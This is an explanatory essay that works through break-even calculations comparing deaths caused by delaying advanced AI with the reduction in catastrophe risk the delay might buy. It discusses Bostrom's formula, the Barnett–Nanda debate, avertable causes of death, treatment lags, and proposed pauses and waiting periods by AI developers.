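# Break-even calculations between deaths from delayed AI and reduced catastrophe risk

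## The question and the simplest calculation

Advanced artificial intelligence could speed up medical research, raise incomes and lengthen lives. Some of the people who build it also think it could kill everyone. If both are possible, delaying the technology would give safety researchers more time to make a catastrophe less likely, but some people would die before better medicine could save them. A break-even calculation finds how much a delay must lower the chance of catastrophe to save as many lives as are lost during the wait.

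In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes both building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and going without it as dangerous. Without it, some 170,000 people will go on dying every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, but it might also kill everyone. Bostrom likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. Each month without the operation carries a small risk of a fatal heart attack, while the operation carries a large, immediate risk of death. A better surgeon may become available if the patient waits, but the patient might die first.

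### The formula

*Launch* is the moment when someone fully deploys an AI that could bring both the large benefits and the catastrophe. Such systems would probably arrive gradually, but Bostrom uses a single date for simplicity. The *delay* is how long launch is postponed. *Catastrophe risk* is the probability that launch kills everyone. The *mortality hazard* is the yearly probability of dying, averaged over the world's population, and the *avertable share* is the fraction of deaths during the delay that the AI would have prevented. The *break-even reduction* is the fall in catastrophe risk at which the delay's benefit equals its harm.

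The cost of a delay, in lives, is the population times the mortality hazard times the avertable share times the number of years. The benefit is harder to count, because the catastrophe may never happen. The usual tool here is expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. A 1% chance of 8.3 billion deaths therefore counts as 83 million deaths, even though no possible outcome contains 83 million: either everyone dies or nobody does. On this reckoning, a delay that lowers catastrophe risk saves the population times the fall in risk. Setting cost equal to benefit, the population appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

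break-even reduction = mortality hazard × avertable share × years of delay

Because the population size cancels out, an average person could do the same calculation for their own survival. Waiting a year exposes them to their ordinary chance of dying that year, part of which the AI would have removed. The wait is worth it if it reduces their chance of being killed by AI by more than that part.

The figures come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which is still the latest edition. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, gives that edition's 2026 projections of 8.3 billion people and 7.7 deaths per thousand, or about 64 million deaths. For 2025, Ritchie and Mathieu's regularly updated page *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023) puts the number at 63 million, and Statistics Times (2025) gives 172,975 deaths a day. Bostrom's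 rounder 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of 8.3 billion. The INED figures give 0.77%, but 0.75% is close enough because everything else in the calculation is much less certain.

If the AI would have prevented every death, delaying it by a year loses 62 million lives. Each percentage point cut from the catastrophe risk saves 83 million lives in expectation, so the delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by 62/83, or about 0.75, percentage points. If the AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay loses 6.2 million lives and breaks even at a reduction of 0.075 points. The break-even reduction is proportional to the length of the delay.

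| Delay | Deaths from all causes | Break-even reduction if all are avertable | If half are | If a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 million | 0.06 points | 0.03 points | 0.006 points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.75 points | 0.38 points | 0.075 points |
| 5 years | 310 million | 3.8 points | 1.9 points | 0.38 points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 0.75 points |

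The figures for longer delays are approximations. A fixed group of people with a constant annual hazard of 0.75% loses slightly less than 7.5% of its members in ten years, because the group shrinks each year. But the hazard for people alive today will rise as they age, which increases the loss.

Two trades proposed by Matthew Barnett, who argues for faster AI development, are a good test of the formula. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The first trade is worthwhile at any avertable share, because a one-year delay needs a reduction of at most 0.75 points to break even. A ten-year delay can need as much as 7.5 points, so Barnett is right to refuse the second trade unless the avertable share is below about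 13%. His estimate that a decade's delay would lose nearly a billion people who might have been saved looks too high, since about 620 to 640 million people die in ten years at the present rate, including some whom no medicine would save. Even with the lower figure, the second trade is still a bad one.

### Percentage points and relative cuts

A fall in catastrophe risk from 10% to 9% is one percentage point, or a relative cut of 10%. Someone who hears that a delay would "cut the risk by 10%" and takes this to mean ten percentage points will overstate the benefit tenfold here.

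The break-even reduction is in percentage points, so how hard it is to achieve depends on the initial risk. Estimates of that risk vary widely, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20% for extinction caused by AI, and Elon Musk has given figures as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is vaguer and need not mean extinction.

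If the starting risk is 10% and every death is avertable, a one-year delay must remove 7.5% of that risk to break even. At a starting risk of 1%, the same delay must remove three quarters of it. Below 0.75%, a one-year delay cannot break even, even if it makes the AI perfectly safe. If only a tenth of deaths are avertable, all of these thresholds are ten times lower. Two people can therefore agree on the formula and on the proportion of the risk that a year of safety research removes, but still disagree about the delay because one starts from 10% and the other from 0.5%.

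### Whose lives are in the count

The formula counts deaths among people who are alive, or will be alive, during the delay and the launch. This fits a person-affecting view, on which the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss because people who never exist can't miss out.

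An impersonal view also counts good lives that would otherwise never exist. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, while a year's delay would harm them very little, so the break-even reduction can be a tiny fraction of 0.75 points. A 2003 paper by Bostrom took this view and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. His 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view, leaves the impersonal view for future work, and mostly recommends short delays or none.

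### Who makes the comparison, and why

The claim that slowing AI kills people predates most of the calculations. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in an October 2023 manifesto, as Fortune (2023) reported, that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives." That is true if AI would save anyone at all, but it leaves out the lives that delay might save. Barnett weighs both and favours acceleration on the empirical grounds that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly lower the risk. Barnett argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and that a pause mostly interrupts that process. If this is right, delay fails the break-even test however small the share of deaths AI could avert, provided it is above zero. If it's wrong, and a year of work would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, a year's delay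 passes the break-even test even if AI could avert every death. The main dispute between Barnett and people who want to slow down is therefore how much delay would reduce the risk.

People who want a pause usually begin with the size of the risk. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", in a post that Axios reported had drawn over 110 million views. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. In the formula, a 10% catastrophe risk amounts to 830 million expected deaths, about as many as the world now sees in 13 years. Advocates of delay can fairly use this comparison to show what is at stake, but it does not by itself justify a delay of 13 years, or even of one, because only the part of the risk that the delay removes counts as a benefit.

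Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, however, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it soon, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. If they are right, a delay would cause hardly any additional deaths, because an AI built soon would be very unlikely to save the people who die in the meantime.

Other calculations help to decide when to pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates the value of pausing in each month of a scenario with very rapid AI progress. Pausing for the first month reduces cumulative hazard, a running total of catastrophe risk, by 0.117. Pausing in later months reduces it by less, and from about month 16 a pause does harm, because the current model is already dangerous by then and further safety research has little left to protect. A month of ordinary mortality comes to about 0.0006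 on the same scale, so the benefit of pausing for the first month is almost two hundred times the harm from deaths during the delay. The result depends heavily on the assumed speed of safety research. If the pause also moves computing power into safety work, the first month reduces cumulative hazard by 0.255.

Economists have approached the question through economic growth. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who asked how much extinction risk people would accept in return for much higher incomes. He found that the answer depends on how averse they are to risk. By contrast, a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, included in Bostrom's review of earlier work, argues that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances by making it rich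 enough, sooner, to spend heavily on safety.

### Assumptions behind the formula

Three multiplied numbers cannot hold much of the world. Apart from the treatment of future generations, the formula depends on these assumptions:

- The length of the delay is known. A one-year pause may move launch by much less than a year if developers catch up afterwards or carry on in secret. It then costs fewer lives, and probably buys less safety too.
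- The AI starts preventing deaths at launch, and nothing else would have prevented them in the meantime. New treatments need clinical trials, factories and clinics. Some of the people who die during a delay would have died anyway before the first treatment reached them, and ordinary medicine or weaker AI might save others.
- Launch goes well. Strictly, the cost of waiting needs multiplying by the probability that the AI doesn't kill everyone. At a catastrophe risk of 10% this brings the break-even reduction for one year down from 0.75 to about 0.68 points. At 50% it comes down to about 0.38.
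- Waiting adds no dangers of its own. Bostrom points out that a pause prolongs the world's exposure to war, engineered pandemics and the misuse of existing AI, some of which more advanced AI could have helped to contain. Any such danger raises the hurdle.
- Only deaths matter. Lost income, poverty and illness that doesn't kill are absent from the cost, and so is whatever people might gain from a slower and less disruptive change.
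- Every death weighs the same, whoever dies and whenever. Many of those who die in a normal year are old, whereas a catastrophe would kill children as well. Counting the ordinary years of life that each person loses therefore favours delay. That changes if the AI would have given the old many healthy decades, because they then have almost as much to lose as the young.
- A catastrophe kills everyone, and anything short of that counts for nothing. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and adds, in the words that Axios quotes, that "most people could die". Most is not all, and a permanent loss of control that killed nobody would not register in the formula.
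- A gamble is as good or bad as its average. In the formula, 62 million deaths spread over a year are exactly as bad as a 0.75% chance that all 8.3 billion people die together. Anyone who finds the second prospect worse will accept a delay for a smaller fall in risk.

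## Stating what is delayed and by how much

The delay in the break-even formula is the time between two launch dates, the one without the policy and the one with it. Nobody knows the first date, and people rarely state it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the delay is ten years, and the reduction in catastrophe risk needed to break even is at most 7.5 percentage points. If it would otherwise arrive in 2038, the delay is two years, and the reduction needed is at most 1.5 points.

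### Never or later

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, they would have 1,400, if medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − catastrophe risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the risk must be below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%.

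The thresholds are this high because never launching denies the whole benefit to everyone alive, while a year's delay denies it only to the people who die that year. On Bostrom's first set of numbers, with a catastrophe risk of 50%, launching now is far better than never launching. But a year of safety work that cut the risk to 49% would still be worth the wait, because the break-even reduction is about 0.38 percentage points. Showing that AI is better than a permanent ban therefore doesn't show that it should be launched now.

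Even the best-known proposal for a ban may be a proposal for delay. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long wait.

### Slower development or a pause before launch

A policy can delay development of the dangerous AI, or it can make developers wait to launch it once they have it. Either way, a one-month delay postpones launch by a month, so it adds the same number of deaths under the formula. Bostrom thinks the length of the wait before launch is easier to choose because it may be up to a few company leaders or policymakers, while development time depends largely on technical difficulty and competitive investment.

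Slower development also delays the weaker systems built along the way and whatever medical benefits they would have brought, while a pause at the end leaves those systems in use. Researchers may also learn more per month during a pause at the end, because they would have the finished system to study.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slower development because an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. It adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

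### One company, one country or the whole world

The first developer to launch sets the launch date, so a company that pauses alone can delay that date only if it is in the lead, and only until its closest rival launches. Suppose the leader would launch in January and its closest rival in April. If the leader pauses for six months, the launch date moves by three months, to April. A six-month pause by the rival wouldn't change the date.

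Under Amodei's September plan, his own company first admits outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and finally democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months but, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress stopped. The two estimates are compatible because a lead measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the follower may take longer to make the same progress.

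On these figures, one country acting alone could postpone launch by about a year, and a delay of five or ten years would need an international agreement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes this point in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

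A company that pauses alone also has to consider who will launch instead. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley gives an example in which a good outcome has about an 80% chance if the careful company launches first and a 60% chance if a rival does, so pausing raises the risk if it lets the rival launch first.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*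 (2026) reported that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

Anthropic postponed a training run for six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland reports that his group's model of AI progress gives a median resulting delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. At 170,000 deaths a day, between 340,000 and 510,000 people die in two to three days, or about 0.005% of humanity, compared with about 7.1 million, or 0.09%, in six weeks. Both counts are upper limits because they treat every death as avertable. If a rival launches first, the postponement may cause no additional deaths.

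A pause can delay AI by less than its own length, partly because the company catches up afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, models a company whose computing power doubles every six months, even while development is paused. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at almost everything. Suppose it pauses for the first 12 months, then goes back to using half its computing power to improve its models. It now has four times as much computing power as when it stopped, which doubles the speed of research in Gan's equations. It reaches the final milestone about 23 months after the pause began, only about five months late, although the earliest milestones still come almost a year late. Whether the pause causes closer to five months of deaths or twelve depends on which milestone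 brings the medicine that would have prevented them.

A delay can also be longer than the pause that causes it. Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after each new frontier model is trained, before its developer may use it to help build better ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The lost time adds up because the wait recurs with every new frontier model, but it adds up slowly because researchers carry on with the previous one, which is only a little worse.

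Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait would, by his estimate, delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He calls his assumptions generous, since the longer wait would have to begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

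| Policy | Delay | Deaths during the delay, at most | Break-even reduction, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause, if launch moved by the full six weeks | 42 days | 7.1 million | 0.09 points |
| Six-week pause in pretraining, as Lifland models it | 2–3 days | 0.34–0.51 million | 0.005 points |
| 14-day wait for each new model, as Gould and Bostock model it | 37 days | 6.3 million | 0.08 points |
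| 60-day wait for each new model, as Gould and Bostock model it | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 points |

On these estimates, the two-week wait that Anthropic offered as an experiment would lead to at least twelve times as many deaths as its six-week pause, if the leading developers kept to it throughout. The wait is still short. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Gould and Bostock similarly complain that even the 60-day wait is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

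### Small delays and the safety they buy

The break-even reduction is proportional to the actual delay in launch. If catastrophe risk starts at 10%, a pause that delays launch by six weeks would have to remove just under 1% of that risk to break even, while one that delays launch by two or three days would have to remove about 0.05% of it.

If a six-week pause delays launch by only a few days, the safety gained may shrink much less than the delay does. Anthropic's staff still have six weeks to secure the weights and improve the alignment of the next model. If they use that time for work that would otherwise have come too late, the pause would be well worth it, because it would add six weeks of safety work and only a few days of deaths from the later launch.

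The pause may add less safety for its length than it seems to, because some of the safety work would have gone on alongside the training run. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case the pause causes no deaths, but it probably adds little safety either. What Anthropic learns makes other companies' systems safer only if they adopt it.

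How much safety a pause brings also depends on how the developer uses the computing power it frees. Gan compares two pauses of equal length. If all the computing power goes to serving customers, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed, since the company still learns something from the models in use. If the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research instead, safety knowledge grows at 2.16 times its usual speed, so the second pause yields over four times as much of it as the first. Gan also describes a rule that doesn't delay launch, under which the company moves computing power from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. Customers get less service, and some people could die as a result if those customers include hospitals or medical researchers.

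Other safety gains require a later launch date. Legislatures and treaty negotiators need calendar time, and six weeks without one training run gives them hardly any more. Some faults also take time to appear. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects stronger models to have more problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or one works for a long time. She suggests a minimum testing period that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90.

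### Holding back only the riskiest systems

Most people who want to slow AI have no quarrel with software that reads mammograms. A *selective delay* holds back the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe and lets other AI continue, including AI for medicine. The cost is then only the deaths that the held-back systems would have prevented and the permitted ones do not:

break-even reduction = mortality hazard × (avertable share with all AI − avertable share with permitted AI) × years of delay

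Suppose the most capable AI would prevent half of all deaths. Delaying all AI for a year then breaks even if it lowers catastrophe risk by 0.38 percentage points. If the delay still permits weaker systems that could prevent a fifth of deaths in that year, the required reduction is about 0.23 points. If those systems could prevent 45% of deaths, it is 0.04 points.

Proposals differ in which uses of AI they delay. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, the company will not use a new model for research on making future models more capable, but it may use the model for medicine or safety research from the first day. annawang would restrict all internal use except safety testing, but only for models above a minimum level of capability, so that harmless models are exempt. Gan's pause in which all computing power serves customers would stop research but raise customers' share of that power from 45% to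 100%, so existing models could do more than twice as much medical work as before, if there were demand for it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity are generally more capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a simple version, in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity than today's for at least the next few months. They think it would help, but less than other proposals, partly because developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but might still be extremely capable. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses advances made after pretraining.

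A selective delay causes few extra deaths only if the permitted AI can do the medical work. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but it is hard to say how much of that needs models that nobody has built yet. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of the most capable would cut death rates quickly, because clinical trials take time, and warns that specialised systems could create their own dangers.

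Bostrom allows that medical breakthroughs could come from weaker AI, or from very capable AI that developers use for particular tasks without deploying it fully. Such breakthroughs would make waiting much less deadly. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without a launch, he says, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Five years at the present death rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it is roughly equivalent to nine and a half years at the present rate.

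## Counting the deaths a delay would cause

The avertable share in the break-even formula could be anything from 0% to 100%. It depends on what people die of and how many of those deaths new medicine could prevent and existing medicine would not.

### What people die of

*Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (2025), by the GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, estimates that 60.1 million people died worldwide in 2023. The estimate comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which tracks death and illness in every country. It is slightly lower than the United Nations figure, but the population was also smaller in 2023, and the mortality hazard is about 0.74%. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* breaks the total down by cause.

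| Cause of death | Share of deaths | Deaths in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart diseases | 32% | 19 million |
| Cancers | 18% | 11 million |
| Other non-communicable diseases, such as diabetes and dementia | about 25% | 15 million |
| Infectious diseases | about 14% | 8 million |
| Childbirth, newborn disorders and malnutrition | 3.6% | 2 million |
| Injuries and everything else | about 7% | 4 million |

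Children under five account for 4.67 million of the deaths, or about 8%. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), from the same programme's Causes of Death Collaborators, gives a mean age at death of 63.4 years. The mean is 80.9 for women in high-income countries and 35.6 for men in sub-Saharan Africa, partly because so much of the African population is young. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths worldwide will occur at age 80 or later, up from 17% in 1995, so the longer AI's medical benefits take to arrive, the more the count depends on what AI can do for very old people.

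### What new medicine could prevent

Preventing some of these deaths requires no new science. Tuberculosis, HIV, malaria and diarrhoeal diseases killed about 3.6 million people in 2023, according to the Causes of Death Collaborators, although doctors have known how to cure tuberculosis since the 1950s and how to control HIV since the 1990s. AI would save these patients only if it made treatment cheaper or easier to deliver, or made their countries richer, which is a separate part of the calculation.

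Much the same applies to heart disease and diabetes. In a press release on the science news site Scimex, the Global Burden of Disease researchers say that tackling known risks, such as high blood sugar and excess weight, could prevent nearly half of all death and disability. An avertable share of one half therefore doesn't depend on a cure for ageing. But people have known about most of these risks for decades and still die of them, so reaching that share would take treatments that require little effort or money from patients.

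Ordinary progress will also prevent some deaths during a delay. The age-standardised death rate, which removes the effect of an ageing population, fell by 67% between 1950 and 2023. That is about 1.5% a year, and another ten years at that pace would lower death rates by 14%. Faster progress looks possible without superintelligence. *Global Health 2050*, a report cited by the Causes of Death Collaborators, concluded that well-targeted health spending could halve the chance of dying before 70 by the middle of the century. Existing AI may also help. A delay therefore causes only the deaths that advanced AI would have prevented beyond those prevented by ordinary progress and existing AI.

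If advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths from non-communicable and infectious diseases and a quarter of other deaths, it would prevent 47% of deaths overall. If ordinary medicine and existing AI would have prevented 14% by the same date, the avertable share is 33%. A one-year delay then breaks even if it reduces catastrophe risk by 0.25 percentage points. The 14% is an extrapolation, and the other fractions are guesses. Still, an avertable share close to 100% is hard to reach without assuming that AI more or less ends ageing.

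### Lags before the benefits arrive

A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to approval. AI might find a promising molecule in days, but researchers would still have to follow patients long enough to see whether fewer of them die. Then somebody has to make the drug and get it to patients around the world. Effective combinations of HIV drugs have existed since 1996, but HIV still killed over 800,000 people in 2023.

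Launching AI a year later would also delay the resulting discoveries, trials and factories by a year. The delay would therefore cause many deaths, even though nobody would have had the new medicine during that year. Most of these deaths would come after that year, among people who would otherwise have been some of the first to get each treatment.

Take an AI whose medicine does nothing for the first five years after launch, then prevents 10% of deaths in the sixth year, 20% in the seventh and so on up to 50% in the tenth, where it stays. With 62 million deaths a year, a one-year delay has these effects:

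| Year after the original launch date | Deaths prevented if launch is on time | Deaths prevented if launch is a year late | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 10% | 0% | 6.2 million |
| 7 | 20% | 10% | 6.2 million |
| 8 | 30% | 20% | 6.2 million |
| 9 | 40% | 30% | 6.2 million |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 6.2 million |
| 11 onwards | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The extra deaths total 31 million, exactly half of one year's deaths, and none of them occur in the year of the delay. If *a*(*t*) is the share of deaths prevented *t* years after launch, the extra deaths from a delay of *d* years equal yearly deaths times the sum of *a*(*t*) − *a*(*t* − *d*) over all years. Almost all the terms cancel, leaving yearly deaths × *d* × the final share. A lag of 20 years instead of five would give the same total. The avertable share in the break-even formula is therefore the share that AI's medicine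 eventually prevents, not the share it would have prevented in the first year.

The cancellation works only if the delay pushes back all the benefits by the same amount, and it may not. Suppose ordinary medicine and existing AI alone would provide 20% protection by the sixth year. In the table, delaying the launch then adds no deaths in years six and seven, because people have that much protection either way, and the total extra deaths fall from 31 million to about 19 million. A long lag gives ordinary medicine more time to provide the same protection, which is the main reason lags reduce the number of deaths a delay causes.

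The number of deaths also depends on how prepared countries are to deliver new treatments. If clinics in poor countries could not deliver a treatment before 2045 regardless of when it was discovered, then discovering it in 2033 instead of 2032 would cause no extra deaths among their patients. Governments could also use the delay to build factories and shorten approval, so that the medicine spread faster once it came. However, yearly deaths are rising, which slightly increases the number of deaths from a delay. Barnett uses figures of 63 million now and 74 million in 2035, which is growth of about 1.6% a year, roughly twice the growth rate of the population. The same delay in treatment would therefore cause somewhat more deaths ten years from now than today.

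### Deaths and years of life

Preventing a death means postponing it, and the count so far doesn't include how long each death would be postponed. The Global Burden of Disease study measures this by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by a standard life expectancy for that age, based on the lowest death rates that any country achieves at each age. By this measure, the world lost 1.81 billion years of life in 2023, an average of 30 per death. The average was 54 years for deaths from infection, childbirth, newborn disorders and malnutrition, and about 25 for all others. The first group made up about a sixth of deaths but nearly a third of the lost years, and these are largely the deaths that need the least new science to prevent.

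People killed in a catastrophe would lose more years of life on average, because only 10.6% of the world's population is 65 or older, according to INED. An average person, in their early thirties, has roughly 55 years left on the same standard table. Someone who dies during a delay therefore loses, on average, a little over half as many ordinary years as someone killed in a catastrophe. If every death is avertable, the break-even reduction in catastrophe risk for a one-year delay falls from 0.75 to about 0.41 percentage points.

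Even that figure is too high if AI cures diseases one at a time, because someone saved from a heart attack at 80 may well die of cancer at 84. Among adults, the yearly risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. Curing all heart disease would remove 32% of that risk, which is like making everyone four and a half years younger. Curing all cancers would add a little over two years. Curing every non-communicable disease would cut the risk by three quarters, which is the same as halving it twice, and so would add about 16 years.

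A cure for heart disease might give an 85-year-old five more years, but the anti-ageing treatment behind Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years might give them centuries. That life expectancy implies a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%. The treatment would have to reverse ageing, not just stop it, because the yearly risk of death at 85 is around one in ten, and a person who stayed at that risk would live another ten years on average.

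To count years instead of deaths, the break-even formula needs one more factor:

break-even reduction = mortality hazard × avertable share × years of delay × (years gained per death prevented ÷ years a catastrophe takes from an average person)

For the last of these, the table below adds the years gained from each cure to Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years. The break-even reductions are for a one-year delay.

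| What AI achieves | Deaths prevented | Years gained per death prevented | Years a catastrophe takes | Break-even, counting deaths | Break-even, counting years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures heart disease | 32% | 14 | 45 | 0.24 points | 0.08 points |
| Cures all non-communicable diseases | 75% | 21 | 56 | 0.56 points | 0.21 points |
| Gives everyone the health of a 20-year-old | 90% | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0.68 points | 0.68 points |

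The arithmetic is rough, but better data would not change the pattern. If AI ends ageing, counting deaths and counting years of life lost give the same result. If AI only cures diseases, a delay needs only about a third as large a reduction in catastrophe risk to break even when one counts years instead of deaths. People who argue for speed by saying that every death from old age is as great a tragedy as any other are assuming a cure for ageing, whether or not they say so. Barnett states the assumption when he says that, in years lost, deaths from old age are comparable to deaths in war provided that AI greatly lengthens human life.

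### Barnett and Nanda on a ten-year pause

He made that remark in an online argument with Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher. In 2022, Nanda had written a post, *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, on how to introduce people to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Nanda argued that at least a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in one's lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance of engineered diseases doing so, are enough to justify working on these risks. Nanda thought talk of distant generations was an unnecessary distraction.

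About three years later, Barnett claimed that slowing AI would lead to more deaths in the near term. Nanda replied that this counts against slowing down only if the existential risk is low enough or if slowing down would hardly change it, and he accepted neither condition. Barnett then used Nanda's post to suggest some numbers. He assumed a 2% risk and, in what he considered a generous assumption, that a ten-year pause would halve it to 1%. He also assumed that an average of 68 million people would die each year over the decade and that AI could have prevented all of those deaths. The pause would then kill 680 million people, or 8.3% of humanity, which is about eight times the one-percentage-point reduction in risk. Barnett added that even a two-year pause would not be justified if it halved the risk. This follows from his assumptions, because the deaths over two years would be at least 1.5%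 of humanity.

Nanda largely conceded the arithmetic. He agreed that pausing is bad on utilitarian grounds if it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and if future people count for nothing. But the 1% in his post was a lower bound that he thought he could easily defend, and he expected a pause to lower the risk by notably more than that. He also thought a true pause was almost impossible, and expected that better policies could get many of its benefits while letting biotechnology advance.

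Nanda's threshold of one percentage point a year is close to the 0.75 points given by the simple formula, and like Barnett's calculation it assumes that AI could avert every death. That assumption matters more for the two-year pause than for the ten-year one. The ten-year pause passes the break-even test only if the avertable share is below about 12%. The two-year pause passes if the share is below about 60 to 65%, depending on whether one uses today's death rate or Barnett's 68 million. At the 33% worked out above, the deaths caused by a two-year pause would be equivalent to about half a point of catastrophe risk, while the pause would reduce that risk by a whole point. Barnett's rejection of the ten-year pause is therefore well supported, but his rejection of the two-year pause depends on AI preventing most deaths.

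Nanda and Barnett then argued over whether slowing AI was in Nanda's own interest. Nanda, in his mid-twenties, said it very much was, because he was unlikely to die of natural causes in the next 20 years, though he would feel otherwise if he expected to die of old age within five years. Barnett answered that a typical American man of 25 has a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, which was about his own estimate of the chance that AI would kill him in the next 20 years. He also asked whether Nanda had no elderly relatives he cared about. Nanda put his own risk from AI above 4%. He later had an AI research tool estimate his ordinary risk of death over the 20 years, which gave 1.5 to 3%. That included 0.5 to 1% from chronic illness, which he thought AI would probably help a lot with.

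Nanda offered a hypothetical in which superintelligence could arrive in two years with a 2% chance of killing everyone, or after a 20-year pause with a 1% chance. He said he could more or less see Barnett's point from a selfish point of view. On his own figures the choice is nearly a tie for him, because the pause lowers his risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point but adds a risk of between half a point and three points that he dies during the wait. For an average person, the risk of dying during those 20 years is up to 15 points.

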